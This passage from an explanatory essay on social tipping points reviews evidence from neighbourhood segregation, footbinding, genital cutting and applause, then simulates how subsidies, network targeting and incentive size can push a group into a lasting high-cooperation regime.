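Davis and colleagues do find drastic racial change, but mostly near minority clusters. Of the tracts whose white share fell by 25 points or more in the 1970s, nearly 40% were mostly white tracts directly bordering a minority cluster. Including the next tracts outwards raises the figure to about 60%. They explain this with a model in which households care about nearby tracts as well as their own, so change spreads from the edges of a cluster, much as cooperation spreads along a ring of people who watch only their neighbours. *Strong Spatial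 Spillovers Determine Neighborhood Shape and Neighborhood Change* (2026) describes a similar model for households sorted by income, in which neighbourhoods resist small changes but can shift quickly between equilibria, mostly at cluster edges. If neighbourhoods tip this way, a tract's own minority share is a poor guide to when it will tip.

Newer studies try to measure the feedback directly. *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change* (Bayer, Casey and colleagues, 2025) compares homeowners who get a new next-door neighbour of a different race with homeowners who get one slightly farther away on the same block. Both groups live among the same schools and shops, so a difference in how often they move reflects their response to the neighbour. Black and white homeowners were both more likely to move when the newcomer lived next door. This is good evidence of feedback, but it doesn't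 show that the feedback slope is above 1.

Caetano and Maheshri (2017), in *School segregation and the identification of tipping behavior*, estimate how much parents in Los Angeles cared about the race of their children's classmates between 1995 and 2012, then simulate how each school's enrolment would develop. Some schools have tipping points, at widely varying levels, and others have none. Many schools were still moving towards an equilibrium in 2012, so their racial mix that year did not show where they would settle.

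Even where people react to one another's choices, those reactions may not be the main cause of change. The share of American schools with concentrated minority enrolment roughly doubled between 2002 and 2018, while the share of segregated white schools fell even faster. Caetano and Maheshri, in *Explaining Recent Trends in US School Segregation*, find that Hispanic immigration drove these trends more than parents' reactions to one another did.

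Tipping points also depend on where else people could live. Blair (2017), in *Outside Options (Now) More Important than Race in Explaining Tipping Points*, estimates that the typical tract's tipping point rose from 15% in 1970 to 42% in 2010. In *Beyond Racial Attitudes*, Blair (2023) reports that differences in tipping points between cities at first followed white residents' racial attitudes, but later depended more on those residents' alternatives. A higher tipping point therefore need not mean greater tolerance, because families also stay when they have nowhere better to go.

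### Footbinding and genital cutting

For centuries, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet to keep them small, which crippled the girls. The political scientist Gerry Mackie, in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), argues that the custom lasted because a bride's family needed to meet the expectations of other families. Parents who stopped alone risked leaving their daughter unmarried, even if everyone disliked the practice. On this account, universal binding and no binding were both stable.

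Footbinding ended quickly. In Dingxian, a rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and practically zero in 1919, according to the figures Mackie cites. He gives much of the credit to associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons supplied husbands for the unbound daughters, so an association needed only enough members for their children to marry one another, which could be a small part of the population.

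Footbinding ended quickly and did not return, which fits a jump to another regime. But the imperial court came out against it in 1902, the new republic banned it in 1912, and reformers and missionaries campaigned against it. Machine-made cloth also undercut the spinning and weaving that girls did at home. These changes made binding less attractive to every family, so the custom might have ended without feedback, as with Norway's switch to electric cars. The evidence would be stronger if, among places with the same laws and trades, binding ended early where an association covered the local marriage market and persisted where none did.

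Mackie expected female genital cutting, the removal of part of a girl's external genitals, to end in the same way. Infibulation is its most severe form. Aid programmes have since organised public declarations in which whole communities promise to stop. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested the idea behind these declarations in Sudan in *Female Genital Cutting Is Not a Social Coordination Norm* (2015). If families are similar and each mainly wants to do what the others do, we would expect nearly all or nearly none of the girls in a community to be cut.

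Researchers estimated rates of female genital cutting in dozens of communities in the state of Gezira. Parents may not answer truthfully about the practice, so the researchers looked at schoolgirls' feet for the henna that families there apply when a girl is cut. Community rates ranged from low to high without a gap in the middle, and families that cut their daughters lived alongside families that did not.

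In the worked example with μ = 1 and b = 1, no community can settle between 17% and 83% when σ is 0.25, but communities with slightly different incentives can settle anywhere in that range when σ is 0.45. The Sudanese pattern therefore suggests that families differ a great deal in how they value the practice. It does not show that they ignore one another, because feedback is still strong when σ is 0.45.

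The coordination view could still be right, because a community is not always a single marriage market. If a village contains two groups that marry only among themselves, and one cuts all its daughters while the other cuts none, the village's rate is intermediate although each group is at an extreme. Measuring rates within marriage groups would settle this. Some communities might also have been moving from one extreme to the other, but it would be a coincidence if many were doing so at once, each at a different stage.

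If preferences vary this much, a public declaration by a third of the families may persuade some of the others, but organisers cannot count on it to persuade everyone. They would have to reach the families most attached to the practice directly.

### The speed of a trend

Even when a population follows a single path, the path's shape may be informative. Michard and Bouchaud's version of the magnet model predicts how the peak speed of a change depends on the peak's duration.

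Suppose that the common incentive rises steadily over time. If people ignore one another, adoption simply follows the bell curve of their costs. A population with half the spread changes twice as fast for half as long, so the peak speed is proportional to the duration to the power −1. Imitation changes this relation when the spread σ is just above 0.399, the limit for a jump when b = 1. Call the distance from the limit d = σ − 0.399. At the centre, adoption changes with s at a rate of 0.399/d, so the peak's height is proportional to 1/d. To find its width, start from the equilibrium equation, s − μ = σz − Φ(z), which near the centre says that s differs from its central value by about

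d·z + 0.066z³.

The peak ends roughly where the second term becomes as important as the first. This happens when z is proportional to √d, and s has then moved by an amount proportional to d·√d, or d to the power 3/2. A height proportional to 1/d and a width proportional to d^(3/2) give

height ∝ width^(−2/3).

Lowering σ from 0.45 to 0.41, for example, makes the peak 4.6 times as high and one-ninth as wide. The rule predicts that the height will grow by a factor of 9^(2/3), or about 4.3, for that change in width. Without imitation, a peak one-ninth as wide would be 9 times as high.

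Michard and Bouchaud tested the prediction on birth rates in 12 European countries from 1950 to 2000, the number of mobile phones in five European countries from 1994 to 2003, and the end of applause at concerts in a Paris studio with audiences of about 1,000. They scaled each series to the same total change, fitted a bell curve to its rate of change and compared the curves' heights and widths.

| Change | Cases | Exponent in the abstract | Exponent in the detailed results |
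|---|---|---|---|
| Birth rates | 12 countries | 0.62 | 0.71 ± 0.11 |
| Mobile phones | 5 countries | 0.71 | 0.62 ± 0.07 |
| Applause | 17 recordings | 0.64 | 0.64 ± 0.07 |

The figures for births and phones are swapped between the abstract and the detailed results, so one of them must contain an error. Either way, all three exponents are close to 0.67 and below 1. Michard and Bouchaud concede that no single match is very impressive, because the data are noisy, and base their argument on the agreement between three such different settings.

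That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because random errors in the widths flatten the fitted line. They put the typical error in a fitted height or width at 20%. If the measured widths vary by about 35% between cases, and the errors in height and width are independent, a 20% error in the widths would turn a true exponent of 1 into a fitted exponent of 0.67. The bias would be negligible only if the widths varied much more than that.

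An exponent below 1 can also arise without imitation. Every series has the same total change, so an exponent below 1 means that the narrow peaks contain a smaller share of that total than the wide ones. In the example above, adoption rises by 36 points between the two half-heights of the peak when σ is 0.45, and by 18 points when σ is 0.41. A brief burst with its own cause, on top of a slow decline, would have the same effect. Michard and Bouchaud argue that the arrival of the contraceptive pill can't be the only cause of the fall in births, since the fall was sharp in West Germany and gradual in Portugal. However, the pill may have become available more quickly in some countries than in others.

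Even a perfect match to the −2/3 rule would be evidence only of amplification, because the rule describes populations that change smoothly. The evidence for a jump is two recordings in which the applause stopped in less than a second, shorter than the echo of the room. A thousand people who ignored one another would be unlikely to stop together like that unless something changed s for everyone, such as a performer starting to speak or the lights coming up. In another recording the applause died away in two stages, and Michard and Bouchaud suggest that half of the audience may have stopped while the other half carried on.

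They also propose a sharper test using applause at large open-air concerts, where people hear mainly those around them and the model predicts an exponent closer to 1. If the exponent there were also 0.64, the match in the studio would probably have some other cause.

### Which changes deserve the name

In *Social Tipping Points*, Tavoni and Pizziol define social tipping points as thresholds at which small changes can trigger rapid shifts in collective behaviour that are hard to reverse. They say the term has no agreed meaning and that people often misuse it, possibly because they misunderstand ideas such as irreversibility. Easterly also urges caution about treating tipping points as a sufficient explanation of segregation.

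Tavoni and Pizziol list support for same-sex marriage in the United States, giving up smoking, and the end of footbinding and genital cutting as cases of rather abrupt tipping. But the Sudanese data give no sign of two regimes in genital cutting. Smoking fell while governments raised taxes and banned it indoors, so the decline doesn't show that a small change triggered it.

Those who use the term can answer that social systems are harder to measure than physical ones. Tavoni and Pizziol point out that culture, institutions and individual behaviour all affect the outcome, which makes a threshold hard to locate even when one exists. They add that a shift can look gradual or abrupt depending on the timescale. They keep the concept because it draws attention to small groups who can start a wider change, and they cite estimates that such groups must make up 10% to 40% of a population. They also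 say that nobody yet knows whether interventions based on the concept are worth their cost.

The looser usage does little harm when it only means that people influence one another. It matters when someone relies on it to decide that a subsidy can end, because behaviour that is merely amplified falls back when the subsidy goes. The following observations would separate a tipping point from a fast but ordinary trend:

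- Similar groups that face the same incentive settle at two distinct levels, with few in between.
- A temporary push has a lasting effect only if it carries adoption past a certain share.
- Behaviour persists after the incentive returns to the level at which the change began.
- A measured response to other people's choices, separated from common causes, gives a feedback slope above 1 at some level of adoption.

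Persistence among people who have already changed is weak evidence of tipping, as with the Indian shops that had already installed a wallet. People choosing for the first time are a better test. After a tobacco tax cut, few teenagers would start smoking if smoking had tipped to a low level, because few people around them smoke, but more would start if taxes had been keeping smoking low.

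## Simulations of whom to pay, how much and for how long

A subsidy can end once it has moved a group into the high regime, if that regime also exists without the subsidy. Take the group with μ = 1, σ = 0.25 and b = 1, which jumps to high adoption when s rises above 0.592 and collapses when s falls below 0.408. Suppose that s is 0.42 without a subsidy and that about 1% of people cooperate. A subsidy that keeps s above 0.592 for long enough moves the group into the high regime, and adoption settles near 90% after the subsidy ends. If s were 0.40 without the subsidy, adoption would fall back to 1% after any temporary subsidy, however large. To keep adoption high, the organisers would then need to follow it with a permanent subsidy, for which 0.02 would be enough.

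### The size and length of the push

The subsidy must last until adoption passes the critical share for the incentive that remains after it ends. At s = 0.42, that share is 74%. In the next table, every cooperator receives the subsidy, and people respond in each period to the previous period's adoption share. The cost is the total per member of the population, in units of b.

| Subsidy | s during the subsidy | Periods until adoption passes 74% | Total cost |
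|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.59 | never (adoption stops at 14%) | 0.02 per period |
| 0.18 | 0.60 | 22 | 0.96 |
| 0.23 | 0.65 | 7 | 0.58 |
| 0.38 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.64 |

The smallest subsidy that works is the most expensive, because adoption stays near 17% for many periods. A slightly smaller subsidy that fails is hard to tell from one that works at first. After five periods, adoption is 11% with a subsidy of 0.17 and 13% with 0.18.

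Stopping payments too early wastes all the money spent. Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, find that groups tip when about 25% of people take part, with a range of 10% to 43%. In these simulations, an organiser who relied on those figures and stopped paying at 43% would see adoption fall back to 1%.

Cutting s too far is also hard to notice at first. Suppose the subsidy has raised adoption to 99%. If s is then cut to 0.42, adoption is 92% after three periods and 90% after both ten and 24. If s is cut to 0.40, adoption is 90% after three periods, 82% after ten and 2% after 24. Returning s to 0.42 within 15 periods would still keep adoption high. After the collapse, the organisers would have to pay for another push above 0.592.

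Cutting s to 0.42 is safe only if the organisers know the group very well. If σ were 5% larger than they thought, or b 1.5% smaller, the high regime would not exist at 0.42, and the field estimates of feedback described earlier are much less precise than that. Keeping s at 0.45 would protect the high regime for any σ up to almost 0.30. It would cost about 0.03 more per member per period, which over 20 periods adds up to roughly the cost of the cheapest push.

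The group with σ = 0.45, whose adoption never jumps, would need the subsidy forever. Raising s from 0.42 to 0.65 lifts its adoption from 20% to 88%, but holding it there costs 0.20 per member per period. Three periods therefore cost more than the whole push in the group with σ = 0.25.

### One-off payments on a network

Organisers can spend less by paying only some people and relying on the rest to follow. In *Activating cultural evolution for good when people differ from each other*, Efferson, Vogt and von Flüe distinguish such a programme's direct effect on the people it reaches from its indirect effect on people who see others change. Mittal and colleagues simulate both effects among 1,000 people who choose between an old and a new product.

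In their model, a person's gain from the new product is their own preference for it, plus 0.5 for each neighbour who uses it, minus 0.5 for each neighbour who uses the old one. Everyone starts with the old product. The planner pays some people just enough to make them switch, so each payment is half the person's number of neighbours, minus their preference. For someone with a preference of 1, the payment is 4 if they have 10 neighbours and 49 if they have 100. The planner pays only once. People then reconsider one at a time, and those who were paid can go back to the old product.

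The network gives a few people many connections and most people few. Preferences follow a symmetric beta distribution, a flexible curve that can have a single hump around the average or split people into two camps. For each way of choosing recipients, Mittal and colleagues find the smallest number that brings adoption to at least 90% in at least three quarters of the simulated populations. They then compare the total payments. The cheapest choice of recipients depends on what the planner knows and on whether people with similar preferences cluster together:

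| What the planner knows | Cheapest recipients in a mixed network | Cheapest recipients in a segregated network |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | The most willing, in every case | Random people if most resist the change, the most reluctant if most favour it |
| Connections | The best connected if most people resist, the least connected if most favour the change, and people in tight clusters in between | The same |
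| Both | The most willing in most cases, especially if preferences vary widely and the average person is nearly neutral | Recipients chosen by connections in more cases than before, and the best connected if most people resist |

The rankings come from a trade-off between how many people someone influences and how likely they are to go back to the old product. A well-connected person influences many others but often goes back, under pressure from the many who haven't switched. A person with few connections costs little and is under little pressure, but influences few people. The most willing people include both kinds, and their preference for the new product helps keep them from going back.

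To check this explanation, Mittal and colleagues ran a version in which nobody can return to the old product. Paying the best-connected people was then the cheapest option over a much wider range of preferences. In some cases, paying the most reluctant people also became cheaper than paying the most willing. Simulations on 74 real networks of American school friends gave results similar to the main model's.

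Segregation changes the ranking of strategies because few links connect willing people to reluctant ones. If the planner pays only willing people, the new product spreads among them and stops there. Strategies based on connections do better because they reach both groups. Every strategy takes longer in a segregated network, and paying the reluctant takes by far the longest, even where it is cheapest. Paying more people than necessary speeds up the change, but beyond some point it adds cost and saves little time.

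The strategies also divide the money differently. Paying the best-connected people concentrates the funds in a small group, because they are few and each is expensive to pay. Paying the least connected requires the most recipients and spreads the money most evenly.

### Why the most willing can be the wrong people to pay

Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their main example is female genital cutting. Families in the model differ in what share of other families must stop cutting before they will stop too. A programme persuades some families to stop, and the others then respond. They argue that paying or persuading the most willing is probably the worst way to produce an indirect effect, because it uses the programme on people who would soon have followed anyway and leaves the hardest cases to social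 influence.

A worked example shows where the two papers differ. It uses the group with μ = 1, σ = 0.25 and b = 1 at s = 0.5, where personal thresholds average 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points and the critical share is 50%. The planner pays each recipient once, the amount they would lose by cooperating alone. The table gives the share of the population that must be cooperating when the payments end, or that the planner must convert for good, for everyone or nearly everyone to follow. Costs are again per member of the population.

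| Recipients | Share needed if recipients can go back | Cost | Share needed if recipients never go back | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most willing | 50% | 0.15 | 50% | 0.15 |
| Random | 50% | 0.25 | 11% | 0.06 |
| Most reluctant | 50% | 0.35 | 9% | 0.09 |

If recipients can go back to not cooperating, everyone responds to the total number of cooperators by the same rule as before, so only that number matters. The planner must get adoption past the critical share whoever receives the money, so it is best to pay the people who will cooperate for the least money. Mittal and colleagues derive the same result for a population without a network, where the critical share is about 40%.

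If recipients never stop cooperating, the planner needs to convert far fewer people by choosing the most reluctant than by choosing the most willing. Converting the most willing 40% isn't enough, because the next person has a threshold of about 44% and doesn't follow. If the planner instead converts the most reluctant 9%, all the willing people are still free to follow. The effect on them is the same as raising s by 0.09 for everyone, which is just enough to remove the low regime.

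Mittal and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Efferson and colleagues' assumption that every recipient costs the same to change. That explains only part of it. In the table, the most willing cost the least per person whether or not recipients can go back, but they are the cheapest group overall only if recipients can go back. The laboratory groups of 12 described earlier, in which paying reluctant members worked best, fit the assumption that recipients cannot go back, because their incentive lasted until the end of the experiment.

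The right assumption depends on the behaviour. A household that accepts money for solar panels will probably keep them, while one that accepts money to take the train can return to its car the next week. Efferson and colleagues assume that the programme changes people's values, but they also consider that the most reluctant may not respond. In a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, participants who most favoured cutting were the least likely to change their views. Under the strongest version of the assumption that reluctant people respond less, a family with a threshold of 95% has only a 5% chance of responding, and the advantage of approaching reluctant families mostly disappears.

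The choice of recipients also matters less than the preferences people already have. Efferson and colleagues simulated 121 distributions of thresholds, with programmes that approached between 10% and 50% of families. Many other families followed when most had low thresholds, and few did when most had high thresholds, largely regardless of which families the programme approached. The choice of families made a clear difference only when the distribution was close to symmetric.

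When families mostly know others with similar views, paying a random sample works best, because it places some converts in every cluster. The planner also doesn't need to know anyone's threshold to choose recipients at random. *The promise and the peril* also models two groups that each want to be different from the other. Few people usually follow the converts in this case, because one group may keep the custom to distinguish itself. After local leaders banned cutting in the Meru district of Kenya in 1956, many girls defied the ban by cutting one another.

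Planners who want to choose whom to pay by threshold need a way to measure thresholds. *Designing social tipping interventions* proposes a method that separates people whose choice depends on what others do from those whose choice doesn't. For populations split between very low and very high thresholds, the paper suggests "stepping stones" that divide the change into smaller steps.

### The smallest group that can tip the rest

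A planner who can permanently convert people to cooperation needs to convert only a *tipping set*. *Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) defines this as a set of people such that, if all of them cooperate, the only remaining equilibrium is for everyone to cooperate. A tipping set is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a tipping set.

In Heal and Kunreuther's simplest example, each of ten players can either earn 0.5 by not cooperating or cooperate and earn 1 for each other player who cooperates. Any single player can then tip the rest into cooperating. If not cooperating pays 4 instead, it takes five players. Heal and Kunreuther prove that, in a large enough group, some set that leaves out at least two people can always tip the rest, provided that each new cooperator raises everyone else's gain from cooperating by at least a fixed amount. If the most reluctant person would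 lose L by cooperating alone and each new cooperator adds at least e to the others' gain, any set with more than 1 + L/e members is enough.

A tipping set can be smaller than this formula implies if each person who joins leads another to join. In another example, the payoff from cooperating is the same as before, but player 1 earns 0.91 by not cooperating, player 2 earns 1.82, and so on up to player 10, who earns 9.1. If player 10 cooperates, player 1 can earn 1 by joining, player 2 can then earn 2, and so on through player 9. No other single player can bring in the whole group. Player 5, for example, brings in players 1 to 4, but player 6 would then earn only 5 by joining instead of 5.46.

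The most reluctant player is therefore the one to convert, as in the table above, but a temporary payment would fail here. Heal and Kunreuther count universal cooperation as an equilibrium of this game, but player 10 earns 9 by cooperating and 9.1 by leaving. If player 10 leaves, player 9 does better by leaving too, and cooperation unravels. A payment of just over 9.1 starts the chain, and a permanent payment of just over 0.1 keeps it from reversing.

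Heal and Kunreuther also prove, under stronger assumptions, that a minimal tipping set consists of the people whose cooperation raises others' gains the most. This ranking leaves out how reluctant people are. In the last example, all ten players have the same influence, but only one can start the chain.

On a network, it matters where the converts are. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) simulates a network of 84 people, 16 of whom always choose the new behaviour. Everyone joins if these 16 have the most central positions, but only a few others join if they have the least central ones. The 16 never go back, so the result agrees with the version of Mittal and colleagues' model in which nobody can go back. Finding the best positions is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method can do it quickly for every large network, but approximate methods often work well.

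### Paying those whom others cannot persuade

A planner with too little money to make success certain can still make it more likely. Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, ask how to do this at the lowest cost. Suppose Ann and Ben must both join a project for it to succeed. Joining costs each of them 0.8, and success is worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Ben. Ann will join only if she thinks Ben is at least 80% likely to join, and Ben needs to think Ann is at least 40% likely to join.

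Ann joins only if she thinks Ben is at least 80% likely to join, and Ben joins only if he thinks Ann is at least 40% likely to. If each has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs, as in a global game, both join when these two percentages add up to 100% or less. They add up to 120%. Paying Ann 0.2 lowers her percentage to 60%, which is enough. Ben would have to be paid 0.4, because each unit of money lowers his percentage by only half as much. To guarantee that both join even if they are pessimistic about each other, the planner would have to cover one person's whole cost of joining, 0.8.

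Ann is the right person to pay because she gains less from success, so Ben's participation does little to persuade her, while Ben gains more and responds strongly once he expects her to join. Ann is also the more reluctant, but she would be the right person to pay even if she weren't. If her cost were 0.5 and Ben's 1.4, she would need 50% and he would need 70%, but paying her 0.2 would still be enough, and paying Ben would still take 0.4.

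Sákovics and Steiner find that, in a large population, the planner should pay the people whose influence on others is greatest relative to their own benefit from success. People's costs, the size of their group and the accuracy of their information don't affect the ranking. Shopping malls follow this rule when they give large rent discounts to department stores, which attract customers for the smaller shops but depend little on those shops.

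The rule helps explain when well-connected people are worth paying. In Mittal and colleagues' main model, a person with ten times as many neighbours has about ten times the influence but is also ten times as sensitive to others, so the ratio of influence to sensitivity is roughly the same for everyone. In a variant where people respond to the share of their neighbours who have changed, well-connected people keep their influence but are no more sensitive than anyone else. Paying the best-connected people is then the cheapest option for every distribution of preferences tested.

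In Sákovics and Steiner's model, people decide only once. *Who matters in dynamic coordination problems?* by Guimaraes and Jardanovski lets people decide repeatedly, some more often than others. The best subsidy at each moment compensates each person for their effect on others, regardless of how often that person decides. The planner in this model maximizes total welfare rather than minimizing the cost of reaching high adoption.

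### An incentive that changes with adoption

The best size for an incentive may also change as cooperation spreads. *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* studies a large population in which cooperating costs c and gives a partner b. An institution rewards cooperators, fines everyone else, or does both, which raises the payoff of cooperating relative to not cooperating by u in total. People compare their earnings with those of a randomly chosen person and tend to copy that person if they earn more.

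People misjudge those earnings. Cooperators underestimate what a non-cooperator earns by a fraction α, and non-cooperators underestimate what a cooperator earns by a fraction β. A negative fraction means they overestimate. Because the benefit b is public, it cancels out of the comparison if α and β are equal, and cooperation then spreads only if u exceeds c. If they differ, a term (α − β)·b·x remains, where x is the share who cooperate. When α is larger than β, the term is positive and grows as cooperation spreads, so it acts like the club benefit in the other models, although nobody's actual payoff changes. When α is smaller than β, the term is negative and makes cooperating look worse as more people do it, so cooperation can settle at a share between 0% and 100%.

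With b = 2, c = 1 and an institution that divides u equally between rewards and fines, the outcomes are:

| Errors | Cooperation dies out | In between | Cooperation spreads from any start |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | u below 1 | no such range | u above 1 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.1 | u below 0.65 | it spreads only from above a critical share (68% at u = 0.8) | u above 1.12 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.7 | u below 0.93 | it settles at a stable share (60% at u = 1.1) | u above 1.21 |

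The middle row is the only one where the institution can use a large temporary incentive followed by a smaller permanent one. It could set u above 1.12 until more than 68% of people cooperate, then cut it to 0.8. It could not remove the incentive altogether, because cooperation dies out when u is below 0.65.

The paper then calculates the cheapest way to reach a high target level of cooperation, assuming that the burden of spending grows with its square. Let u₀ be the incentive that would just keep cooperation constant at the current share. Cooperation grows at a rate proportional to u − u₀, so the burden of each further step is proportional to

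u²/(u − u₀),

which is smallest when u = 2u₀. A smaller incentive takes too long, and a larger one costs too much while it lasts. Without errors, the best incentive is 2c throughout. In the middle row of the table, it falls from about 2.2 when almost nobody cooperates to 1.3 when almost everybody does. The factor of 2 depends on the squared burden. If the burden were simply proportional to the money spent, the institution would do best with the largest incentive it could offer.

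Errors in people's estimates of others' earnings can lower or raise the total cost. If everyone underestimates others' earnings by half, people copy each other more slowly and the total cost rises by a third. The cost is lowest when cooperators think that non-cooperators earn nothing and non-cooperators think that cooperators earn twice their actual earnings.

The calculation includes only spending up to the point where cooperation reaches the target. If α and β are equal, the institution must keep u above c forever to hold cooperation at the target, so the cost of maintaining cooperation will eventually exceed the cost of reaching the target.
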